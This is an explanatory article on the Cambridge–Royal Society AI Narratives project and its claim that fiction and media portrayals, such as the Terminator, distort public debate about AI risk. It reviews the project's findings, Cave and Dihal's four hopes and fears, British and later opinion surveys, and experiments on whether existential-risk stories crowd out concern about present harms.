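# The AI Narratives project and its case that fiction and media distort debate about AI risk

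## What the project was and what its 2018 report found

The AI Narratives project studied how people portray artificial intelligence (AI), in fiction and elsewhere, and how those portrayals affect what the public, policymakers and researchers think of the technology. It was run in 2017 and 2018 by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences. The Royal Society published the project's main report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, in December 2018. Its central claim is that the best-known stories about AI exaggerate both its promise and its dangers, focus too much on humanlike robots, and so may lead the public to debate the wrong issues. This bears directly on debate about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an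 equally permanent catastrophe, because some of the most famous films about AI have roughly that plot.

### Origins, team and funding

The project grew out of an earlier study of British public opinion on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples and data instead of following rules written in advance. During 2016 the Royal Society and the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed just under 1,000 people, then held discussion events in Birmingham, Huddersfield, London and Oxford, some lasting a few hours and others two days. According to the Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017), only 9% of respondents recognised the term "machine learning", though 76% had heard of computers that can recognise speech and answer questions. People at the events worried about accidents, such as those involving driverless cars, about losing jobs to machines or relying on them too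 heavily, about services becoming impersonal, and about systems narrowing their choices. The Society's summary of these concerns does not include a robot uprising. The organisers had presented participants with concrete uses in health, policing and finance, which must have steered the conversation, but the result is still a useful baseline for claims about how stories affect public opinion.

The project also grew out of the Society's work with the British Academy on how to govern the use of data. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says it joined because people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them, so the real ones "arrive pre-loaded with meaning". The team suspected from the start that common stories had lost touch with the science, that frightening ones predominated, and that too narrow a group of people told them. These suspicions look much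 like the eventual findings, so the workshops mostly elaborated on what the organisers already thought.

Seven people wrote the report. Four were from Cambridge: Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat who directed the Leverhulme Centre; Kanta Dihal, a researcher there with a doctorate on how writers explain quantum physics to the public; Sarah Dillon, who led the Centre's programme on AI narratives and justice; and Beth Singler, a research fellow at Homerton College. The other three worked at the Royal Society, Claire Craig as chief science policy officer and Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor as policy advisers. The Leverhulme Trust funded Cave, Dihal and Dillon, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Singler. The four peer reviewers included Zoubin Ghahramani, then chief scientist at Uber, and Amanda Rees, a York sociologist who had spoken at one of the workshops.

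### The four workshops and the evidence they produced

More than 150 experts attended the workshops in Cambridge and London. They included AI researchers, literary scholars, anthropologists, journalists, politicians and people from business.

On 16 May 2017 participants asked which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. Most of the material was history and criticism, but it also included a computational analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control over the machines, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. On 30 May scientists and others who had experienced the public disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change discussed what people working on AI could learn from them. At the workshop on 13 and 14 July, part of the Leverhulme Centre's annual conference, participants discussed how stories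 influence the development of AI and what part the arts and media play. The speakers included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan. Finally, on 3 May 2018, the team presented its conclusions to professional communicators, including journalists from *The Economist* and *Aeon*, BBC staff and the graphic artist Sydney Padua, and asked how researchers and communicators should talk about AI.

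The report is organised expert opinion. The Royal Society team synthesised the discussions and warned that the result is not "a systematic review" of the research in any of the disciplines involved. The report does not count films with humanoid robots or give the share of newspaper articles that mention the Terminator. The team left studies of that kind to others, suggesting an analysis of ten years of media coverage that compares tabloids with broadsheets (the existing work it cited covered only the *New York Times*) and a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers. When the report describes a type of story as "prevalent", the claim is therefore based mostly on the judgement of well-read people, with the subtitle analysis as the main exception. The report also covers only the English-speaking West, mainly the UK, although many of the screen examples are American.

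### What counts as an AI narrative

The team used "AI narrative" to mean any portrayal of a machine, or of a hybrid such as a cyborg, to which people ascribe intelligence. It deliberately defined intelligence loosely, borrowing the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's phrase "the sorts of things that minds can do". The term therefore covers Homer's poetry as well as an advert for a voice assistant, a newspaper article on machine learning and a scientist's public lecture.

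Calling something an AI narrative therefore doesn't imply that it is accurate or inaccurate. The term covers both careful technical warnings and *The Terminator*. To judge whether either is misleading, one has to compare it with the technology, which is a separate task from studying stories.

### Bodies, extremes and a narrow cast

The oldest habit the team identified is embodiment, or showing AI as a physical, usually humanlike, robot. In the *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices. In another legend, he made Talos, a bronze automaton that patrolled Crete and threw stones at pirates. Later examples include Olimpia, the mechanical woman who drives a young man to madness and suicide in E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), and the artificial workers who destroy their masters in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the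 play that introduced the word "robot".

The team offered three explanations. People, at least in the West, tend to regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they start from the human form when they imagine other intelligent beings, as they did with gods, angels and demons. Fictional machines also tend to do human jobs. C-3PO in *Star Wars*, for example, is a translator and diplomat, so it is natural to draw him as a metal version of the person who would otherwise do the job. Finally, film and television need bodies to show on screen. Viewers sympathise easily with the robots in the television series *Westworld* because human actors play them, in plots about escape and self-discovery.

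Nobody at the workshops tested these explanations against one another. The last gets some support from the team's leading examples of AI without a body, which all come from books: E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, where humanity depends on a vast distributed system until it fails; Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, where the AI lives in a mainframe; and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent Minds run society. But a film can also portray AI without a robot, as *Her* (2013) did with little more than a voice. Machines with bodies usually have a sex too, often an exaggerated one. The team's examples are the muscular, aggressive T-800 of the *Terminator* films and the conventionally beautiful Ava of *Ex Machina*.

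Popular portrayals also tend to be extreme, either "exaggeratedly optimistic" or "melodramatically pessimistic". In the hopeful versions AI ends disease and drudgery, and in the bleak ones it makes people obsolete or destroys them. Cave and Dihal grouped these visions into four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear that comes with it. Scientists, as well as novelists and screenwriters, contribute to these extremes. To illustrate grand hopes, the team quoted a 2014 newspaper article by four scientists, including Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, who took their cue from the film *Transcendence* and contemplated the eradication of war, disease and poverty. Whether a hope or a fear is exaggerated depends on what the technology turns out to do. The team wrote in 2018 that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all, and its judgements about exaggeration rely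 heavily on that forecast.

The remaining complaint is a lack of diversity among the people who create the stories, the characters in them and the types of AI they show. In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), a man with no relevant expertise judges whether a female robot has human-like intelligence, and he has the job because he will find her attractive. Stock images of robots tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features, which the team linked to a long history of racist ideas about whiteness and intellect. In one advert for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, a mother sets up the device before she goes out so that it can tell the father how to look after their child.

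The team also suggested that the fear of domination by AI might echo colonial history, in which one group justified its rule over another by claiming superior intelligence. That may help explain why the fear comes so readily to Western audiences, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is correct.

### Why the same stories keep coming back

Other kinds of story exist, such as Lynn Hershman Leeson's film *Conceiving Ada* (1997), in which the AI researcher is a woman and the AI takes the form of a dog and a bird. The team said such stories are little known because of social, economic and literary constraints.

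The social constraint is that women and people of colour find it harder to be heard. They may have less access to training, money and influential platforms, which affects the quality and reach of their stories. Few influential stories seem aimed at them, so they are less likely to engage with the subject, and the team thought this might affect who chooses to work in AI.

Financial pressures narrow the range further. Films are expensive, so studios decide which new ones to approve based on how earlier ones performed. The team quoted the director Lana Wachowski: "Originality cannot be economically modelled." News organisations have smaller budgets but face a similar problem. Digital competition threatens their income, so they try to attract advertising with familiar, sensational headlines and pictures, and journalists under time pressure reuse a small set of images and metaphors. The same pressures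 can also encourage change, because one unconventional hit gives studios a new model to copy. Streaming services such as Netflix have also made it easier for low-budget productions to find a large audience.

The literary constraint is that conflict holds attention, so a perfect world makes a dull story. This is a good explanation of why dystopias outsell utopias, but it does little to explain the utopian extreme, which the team considered equally characteristic of talk about AI. That extreme presumably owes more to people with something to sell or a research field to promote.

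The Royal Society team says the T-800 from the *Terminator* films is the "image of choice" for many British print and online outlets when they discuss AI safety. The economic and literary constraints explain this more than the social one does. The first film came out in 1984, 34 years before the report, and a sixth was due in 2019, so an editor in a hurry could trust readers to recognise the figure. The image also suggests a fight, which a photograph of a data centre does not.

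By 2018 the researchers were fed up with pictures of the Terminator. Craig, Dihal and colleagues wrote on a slide in their presentation *Global AI Narratives* that the team "gets really tired" of them. People who campaign about the dangers of AI have the same complaint. Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* describes the Terminator as a persistent foe of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on nuclear weapons, AI and other threats, because the institute's early press coverage on AI risk invariably featured the robot. So people can dislike the image and still think the risk is real. James Cameron, who directed the original film, was writing another Terminator film in 2025. He was struggling, according to DigiconAsia's *Visionary filmmaker struggles as real AI overtakes his original sci-fi imaginations* (2025), because he did not know what to say "that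 won't be overtaken by real events".

In Japan, by contrast, the team wrote that the figure who most often represents intelligent machines is Doraemon, a podgy and friendly blue robot cat. Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or a tool than as a servant or slave. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, is a friendly hero, and Tetsujin-28 is a giant robot that does nothing without its remote control. These characters all have bodies, so embodiment cannot by itself be what makes Western stories frightening.

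The comparison is weaker than its fame suggests, because it compares a character from children's comics with one from violent action films. It appears in the report under topics for future research, but the Royal Society's press notice, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), put it near the top.

### What followed

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studied the international question in Global AI Narratives, a project that Dihal led from 2018 to 2022. DeepMind's ethics unit and the Leverhulme Trust helped fund it, as did the Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose *Global AI Narratives* grant was $229,960. Most of the scholarship is in two Oxford University Press collections. Cave, Dihal and Dillon edited *AI Narratives* (2020), a history, and Cave and Dihal gathered accounts from around the world in *Imagining AI* (2023). *Imagining AI* came out in paperback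 in 2025, but the newest articles and chapters that Dihal lists in *Publications* date from 2024. Dihal now teaches science communication at Imperial College London and, according to *Dr Kanta Dihal*, is turning the quantum physics thesis into a book. Cave still directs the Leverhulme Centre and, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave* profile, researches both the ethics of AI and the ethics of living longer.

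## Four hopes, four fears and what the British public made of them

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sets out in full the four pairs of hopes and fears that the Royal Society's report borrowed. The article surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and argues that each pair is "mediated by the notion of control". The same researchers soon had survey data to check this claim about how the hopes and fears are connected.

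### How each hope leads to its fear

The hopes follow on from one another. People want to stay alive and healthy, then to be free of work, then to enjoy their free time, and finally to protect all this from others.

Immortality is the hope that AI will help people live much longer by discovering drugs and fitting treatments to each patient. But someone who wants to live far longer than a human body can last will eventually have to enhance or replace parts of it. The matching fear, which Cave and Dihal call inhumanity, is that each replacement leaves less of the original person, until they lose their identity and are more machine than human. *Minding the gap(s)* (Sartori and Bocca, 2022) restated the scheme for an Italian survey and added that people might also lose their values and emotions. The control at stake is control over oneself, because a patient could choose every step and still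 end up not caring about what made a longer life worth having.

Ease is the hope for a life without drudgery. A machine that takes over one tedious task is useful, but one that frees people from work altogether has to do everything they are paid for. Employers then have no reason to pay them, which is the fear of obsolescence. Whether the same machine brings ease or obsolescence depends on who decides which work it does and who gets the income. The owner of a factory may gain leisure from the same robots that replace the staff.

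Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy people's desires, including the desire for company. An artificial friend has no needs of its own, so it can always be available and agreeable. Much of its appeal is that the user controls it, which is poor practice for dealing with people. Someone used to such a friend may stop making the effort with human friends, who get tired and disagree. If enough people do the same, they become redundant to one another, which is the fear called alienation.

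Dominance is the hope for power over others, for instance through smarter weapons. Such a weapon gives its owners an advantage because it can do things that people can't. Uprising is the fear that it will turn on them. The more they rely on it and the less they can check its decisions, the worse off they would be if it stopped obeying.

In the summary of a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal explained the pairs by saying that AI would need humanlike qualities to fulfil people's hopes, and that those qualities would also give it the autonomy to refuse. This fits uprising well but is less convincing for the other pairs, where the fear can come true even when the machine does what people asked. A program can discover drugs without a will of its own, and a company can lay off staff without its software rebelling. Only uprising clearly involves misalignment, in which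 an AI system acts on aims that its developers or users did not intend. "Control" covers both kinds of failure, so it connects the pairs but doesn't explain them very precisely.

### The eight statements and the answers

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked the British public about the four hopes and four fears. Respondents came from an online panel of more than 20,000 people that the market research company GfK managed for the BBC, where Coughlan worked. The researchers invited the whole panel, and 1,078 people completed the survey. They then weighted the answers to match the UK population. Weighting can correct for characteristics such as age and social class, but the one in twenty or so who took part may still have differed from the rest of the panel in other ways.

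Of these respondents, 85% had heard of AI. The rest were asked nothing further, so the results leave out the people who knew least. Those who continued could describe AI in their own words, and then read a short definition of it as computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Next they saw eight statements in random order, each beginning "AI might" and none labelled as a hope or a fear. They indicated which they had come across in the media or in conversation. They also rated how they felt about each, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was, on another ten-point scale.

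The table gives the statements in shortened form and the results as percentages. "Concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, and "excited" and "likely" mean 8 to 10.

| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 |
| Inhumanity | Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 |
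| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 |
| Obsolescence | Make us rely too much on machines and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend, always ready to listen and meet our desires | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 |
| Alienation | Cater to us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 |
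| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried, immortality by a small margin. Dominance worried twice as many people as it excited, and gratification nearly three times as many, although the researchers had classed both as hopes. The percentages are a better guide than the paper's average scores, which the team rounded to whole numbers and which fit the percentages poorly. Gratification's average of 6, for example, is slightly on the excited side.

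The likelihood figures depend a good deal on wording. The statements for ease and dominance describe gradual improvements, whereas immortality requires people to live forever and gratification requires a perfect friend. Unsurprisingly, more than 40% of respondents thought each of the first two likely, and fewer than 20% thought the same of each of the others. Cave and colleagues acknowledged the difference between the statements but still thought it notable that more than 10% considered even the extreme outcomes likely.

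The uprising statement describes computers becoming more powerful than people but doesn't mention an attack, so the 30% who thought it likely were not necessarily predicting a war with robots. In each age group, between 20% and 23% expected it to affect them personally in their lifetime. Among people with more education and higher incomes, 47% had heard of the idea, compared with 39% of the rest. This surprised the researchers, because tabloids so often illustrate stories about AI with the Terminator.

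### Whether people see the hope and the fear as one scenario

The researchers took the results as some evidence that the public also connects each hope with its fear. For example, similar numbers had heard of the perfect friend (gratification, 16%) and of people preferring AI to human company (alienation, 20%). The perfect friend sounds wholly pleasant, yet 30% were concerned about it and only 11% were excited. For alienation, the figures were 51% and 8%. Cave and colleagues inferred that many people recognise a single scenario behind both statements and react to it according to their predispositions, however it is framed. They also thought the general excess of concern supported a claim in the original article: "The conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible."

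This is partly plausible. A perfect friend would be an odd thing to worry about unless one suspected a catch, and some respondents did write about humans being replaced. But people may have suspected a different catch, such as a machine that is always listening, which could seem creepy or a threat to privacy. The survey had no question about the reasons for their ratings. Concern also depended heavily on the framing, or at least on which part of the scenario the statement described. It was 21 percentage points higher for alienation than for gratification, and 38 points higher for obsolescence than for ease. These gaps are hard to reconcile with the idea that people react in much the same way to both halves of a pair.

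The similar levels of recognition are also weak evidence. Immortality and inhumanity are six points apart, and gratification and alienation are four points apart. Pairing immortality with alienation and gratification with inhumanity would have produced smaller gaps, of one point and three points. Dominance and uprising, which the scheme does pair, are 14 points apart.

A more basic problem is that these figures are totals for the whole sample. They don't show whether the people who had heard of a hope had also heard of its fear, or whether the same people worried about both. That would require comparing each respondent's answers to the two statements. A better test would be to show some people the hope alone and others the hope after the fear. The survey is good evidence that many British people distrusted even attractive promises about AI, but it doesn't establish that they did so for Cave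 and Dihal's reason.

Sartori and Bocca put their own versions of the eight statements to 5,391 students and staff at the University of Bologna, and found unease about gratification similar to that in Britain but a different reaction to immortality. Just over half were concerned about AI as a friend, although of the eight statements only ease worried fewer people. Immortality caused more concern than enthusiasm, the reverse of the British result. The sample was not representative of Italy, and 77% of it was under 30. Age, nationality or the changed wording might explain the contrast.

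Obsolescence and alienation worried the most people, at 51% each, and are also the hardest fears to tell apart. The researchers meant obsolescence to be mainly about work and alienation to be about personal relationships, but by an oversight the obsolescence statement mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the concern about obsolescence was about employment.

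### Robots, films and who is in charge

When the survey asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 replied. Of these, 42% described computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, which was better than the researchers had expected, and 25% mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues worried that people who picture AI as a robot will think about armed machines when they should be thinking about biased algorithms. The 25% figure is consistent with people being influenced by films that give AI a body, but robotics and AI also overlap in reality, and a person who mentions robots doesn't necessarily believe that all AI has a body. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, although the question asked only for a description, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

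Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction. Six named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title repeats the words in the question, and two named *The Terminator*. Films may still have had more effect than this suggests, since people can pick up an idea from a film without mentioning it, and the question was about what AI is. Fiction came up much more when Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest and asked them, among other things, to imagine a very negative future with AI. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and about a third used a well-known title as shorthand for a whole scenario, though usually as an illustration and not a prediction. The British survey contains nothing comparable, so it can't show where its respondents' views came from.

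The survey also can't show whether the scheme applies outside the English-speaking West, because Cave and Dihal drew the pairs from Anglophone works. The researchers warned against extrapolating the British results to other countries.

On the last question, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old for anyone to listen to them, some that nobody could stop technology, and others that nobody would ask their opinion. Several blamed companies, scientists or politicians. One wrote, "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence."

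In most stories about AI, humans lose control to machines in an uprising, whereas these respondents felt that other humans already had control. That feeling may also explain the reaction to dominance. The statement refers to "our military power", but Cave and colleagues suggested that people might not identify with their country's military or feel that they have any say in what it does. Such people would worry about smarter weapons even if the military always kept control of them.

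### Where attitudes stand now

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) let people name their own hopes and fears. This tests the scheme's coverage more fairly than asking them to rate eight prepared statements. They recruited 330 Americans online to match the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. They also reused the British question about describing AI to a friend. The largest group, 132 people, described a system that analyses information and makes predictions, while 81, or about a quarter, described a humanlike companion.

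Jobs were the most common theme, with 144 mentions. Better social services, especially medicine, came next with 74, followed by irresponsible uses such as crime and surveillance (66), relief from repetitive tasks (65) and misinformation (55). These themes clearly include the fear of obsolescence and the hope for ease, and better medicine is a modest version of the hope for immortality. The hopes for gratification and dominance are missing from the main themes. Moreira and colleagues also analysed interviews with 100 prominent people in AI, chosen by *Time* magazine. Global conflict was among the top five themes in those interviews, but as a fear.

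Misuse and misinformation don't fit the four pairs well. The scheme describes power from the AI owner's point of view, pairing the hope of dominating others with the fear that the machine will rebel. It has no separate category for the fear of being dominated, spied on or deceived by other people who have AI. That fear is now very common in Britain. In a June survey by the Office for National Statistics (2026), 81% of adults thought AI could make it difficult to tell whether news is fake, and 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent.

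The Americans in the 2025 study were slightly more hopeful than fearful, averaging 0.8 on a scale from -10 to 10. Larger polls since then have found more pessimism. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. In Britain, Ipsos (2026) found in September that 35% think AI is having a positive impact on the world and 49% disagree, compared with 42% and 41% a year earlier. Ipsos also found that 62% fear technological progress is "destroying our lives", the highest figure since it first asked in 1997.

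Only a minority of people think AI could bring ease, the most popular hope in the 2019 paper. The Office for National Statistics found that 25% of adults thought AI could make their job easier and 21% thought it could make their household tasks easier, while 41% saw no way it could improve their lives. Obsolescence worries far more people. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) found that six in ten people in the UK expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five expect it to cause civil unrest. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported similar pessimism in a survey of 37 countries.

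Opinion on medicine is more divided. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, who were split on whether AI would improve patients' health. About half expected it to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. This worry is closer to alienation than to inhumanity, the fear that Cave and Dihal paired with medical progress, so people's worries don't always follow their pairs.

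As for uprising, a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 45% in *Scary Robots*, because the questions were different and YouGov's total includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned.

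## How stories are said to distort debate, and what the evidence shows

Surveys can record what people fear from AI without showing where the fear came from or what it leads to. To explain both, the Royal Society team argued that stories fill the gaps in what people know, and that many of those stories no longer match the technology, a mismatch the team called the disconnect. It argued that the resulting opinions then misdirect public debate, regulation and research funding.

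### From story to policy

The Royal Society team argued that most people know little about how AI works, so they rely on the applications they have used and on the best-known stories about the future. The team had good evidence from the Society's earlier survey on machine learning that people know little about AI. For the influence of stories, it cited a House of Lords committee's report on AI, which came from a parliamentary inquiry and not a study of audiences.

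Hopes and fears do different kinds of damage. Utopian stories raise expectations that the technology can't meet, and developers and communicators may add to the hype by overpromising. If those expectations collapse, people lose confidence in the technology and in those who promoted it. The team gave nuclear power as an example.

Fears that the technology doesn't warrant use up attention. While people discuss implausible machines and humanoid robots, they may neglect fragile digital infrastructure, biased or inaccurate automated decisions and the loss of privacy, all of which are harder to turn into a good story. These fears may also lead people to refuse systems that would help them. Debate about work suffers similarly if it covers only robots that replace people directly and ignores new kinds of business that change what jobs involve.

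The last group affected is policymakers, who either respond to stories that resonate with the public or believe the stories themselves. Misplaced optimism might lead a government to leave the industry alone, so that it grows too slowly for lack of support or grows fast in ways that conflict with society's values. False fears might lead a government to stifle innovation with rules or waste time regulating things that don't need it. Hype can also draw research funding away from other fields and towards whichever one is prominent in the stories.

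Apart from the nuclear example, the team gave no evidence for anything that happens after people form their opinions. It named no regulation inspired by a film and no grant that went to the wrong field because of hype. Its wording was suitably cautious ("can", "may", "could"), and it proposed interviewing scientists to document the disconnect and studying who benefits from the stories that spread. But the account is hard to refute, since inflated hopes can apparently make an industry grow either too slowly or too fast. The team's discussion of genetically modified crops also suggests a different source of misdirected debate, as existing quarrels about corporate power and globalisation became attached to the crops.

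### Whether films change minds

Hilden wrote in *Scientific American* that entertainment "strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI", and attributed this to researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. The study appears to be *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. Most respondents thought AI could replace human jobs, but few thought it could feel emotion. One would expect more of them to think it could feel emotion if they had learned about AI from *Westworld*.

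The evidence that entertainment influences views of AI is a correlation. Survey respondents who found the AI in films, television and games realistic tended to picture real AI as a companion to bond with or a destroyer of humanity, and less often as a threat to jobs or a tool of surveillance. But finding fictional AI realistic is itself an opinion about AI, and either opinion could produce the other. Someone who already expects AI to destroy humanity is likely to find *The Terminator* realistic. The survey therefore doesn't establish that entertainment "strongly shapes" views of AI.

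In an experiment described in Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and varied whether the questions called them "killer robots". They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this before the weapons questions, to bring these films and series to mind, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections.

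This counts against the idea that a mention of killer robots is enough to frighten the public. It is weaker evidence about films themselves, because nobody watched one during the experiment, and keen viewers may differ from other people for reasons unrelated to what they watch. Psychologists have tested the effect of a full-length film. People who watched one with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of humanoids than people who watched a different film. That understanding was associated with feeling more connected to such robots, and through that with more willingness to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later. Fiction can evidently affect attitudes to technology, but in this case it made the technology more attractive.

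### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Many experts assume that this distraction occurs. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars who study AI and its future, online in the summer of 2020. The interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) was, but agreed that the topic drew attention away from other things, including AI's opportunities and more diverse voices. One said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies". Chubb and colleagues acknowledged that they had spoken to insiders. The interviews are good evidence of how insiders think the public behaves, but the insiders may be wrong.

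*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into three questions about each supposed effect of talk about existential risk: whether it happened, whether the talk caused it and whether it diverted anyone from present harms. For instance, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment than such talk, and it also made more people worry about existential risk. According to the paper, distraction is still possible when the talk is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms.

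*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how such narratives affect people's concern. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Only the last experiment included all three ratings.

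As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used that scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically weak 0.12 in the third.

The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the ratings rose slightly. Participants in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

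People who read about extinction don't normally stop caring about biased algorithms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talk of long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. But respondents could rate every harm as serious, whereas editors have limited front-page space, parliamentary committees have limited sittings, and research councils have limited money. Distraction could happen in these institutions without any change in individual concern. Testing for it would mean counting articles, hearings and grants before and after a surge of interest in existential risk. The experiments also measured reactions to five news items immediately after people read them, so they didn't test the effect of watching films about robots throughout childhood.

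### Whether the wording matters

Some critics think everyday language about AI misleads people even when it contains no story. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that a phrase such as "ChatGPT says" presents the program as an intentional speaker, and that decades of science fiction reinforce the habit of treating AI as human. They list 21 concerns about this habit.

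Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think. Between January and May 2026 they gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. The articles on each technology came in two versions, with the same content but more or less anthropomorphic wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will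 replace human workers. The analysis covered the 815 people who passed a reading test.

The humanlike wording had little or no effect, but the articles about catastrophe substantially changed people's views and led them to use more humanlike language about AI. The small effect of wording is more credible because the articles changed opinions in a single session. Hou and colleagues pointed out that wording could still have an effect through years of repetition. By 2026, most participants had presumably been exposed to such wording for years.

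Hoes and Gilardi also found that explicit warnings made people think AI was more dangerous. Whether that counts as distortion depends on whether the warnings are right.

### Reality as the standard

The Royal Society team wrote that many stories are about a very small part of current AI research or about things "decades if not centuries away from becoming a technological reality", but it gave no source for that estimate.

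Forecasts made in 2026 vary widely. In November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He was referring to artificial general intelligence that can do roughly the mental tasks an ordinary person can. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a panel's forecasts for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

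The two forecasts can both be right because the panel's milestone is much harder to reach. The panel's dates are about three decades after 2018, which agrees with the lower end of the team's estimate. Legg's date is less than ten years after 2018, and neither forecast supports "centuries".

The experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 were more dismissive than the Royal Society team. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", because AI was inflexible and could do only narrowly defined tasks. ChatGPT came out a little over two years later. Another interviewee predicted, more accurately, that the future would be "more like Google than like The Terminator". The most capable systems are language models in data centres, so the complaint about humanoid robots has held up much better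 than the complaint about timing.

An arrival date can't settle whether a fear of AI is false, because a dangerous machine that is 30 years away may deserve attention now, and AGI in 2028 might turn out to be harmless. Whether such a system would act against people's interests matters more, and the Royal Society team hardly discussed that.

Hermann (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* that science fiction should not be used as a forecast, because it is drama for a human audience rather than foresight or an assessment of technology. In this view, writers make their machines humanlike or autonomous because the drama needs it, and the AI often stands for something else. Hermann reads *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), and Skynet, the hostile network in the *Terminator* films, as a metaphor for inhumane institutions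 in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024).

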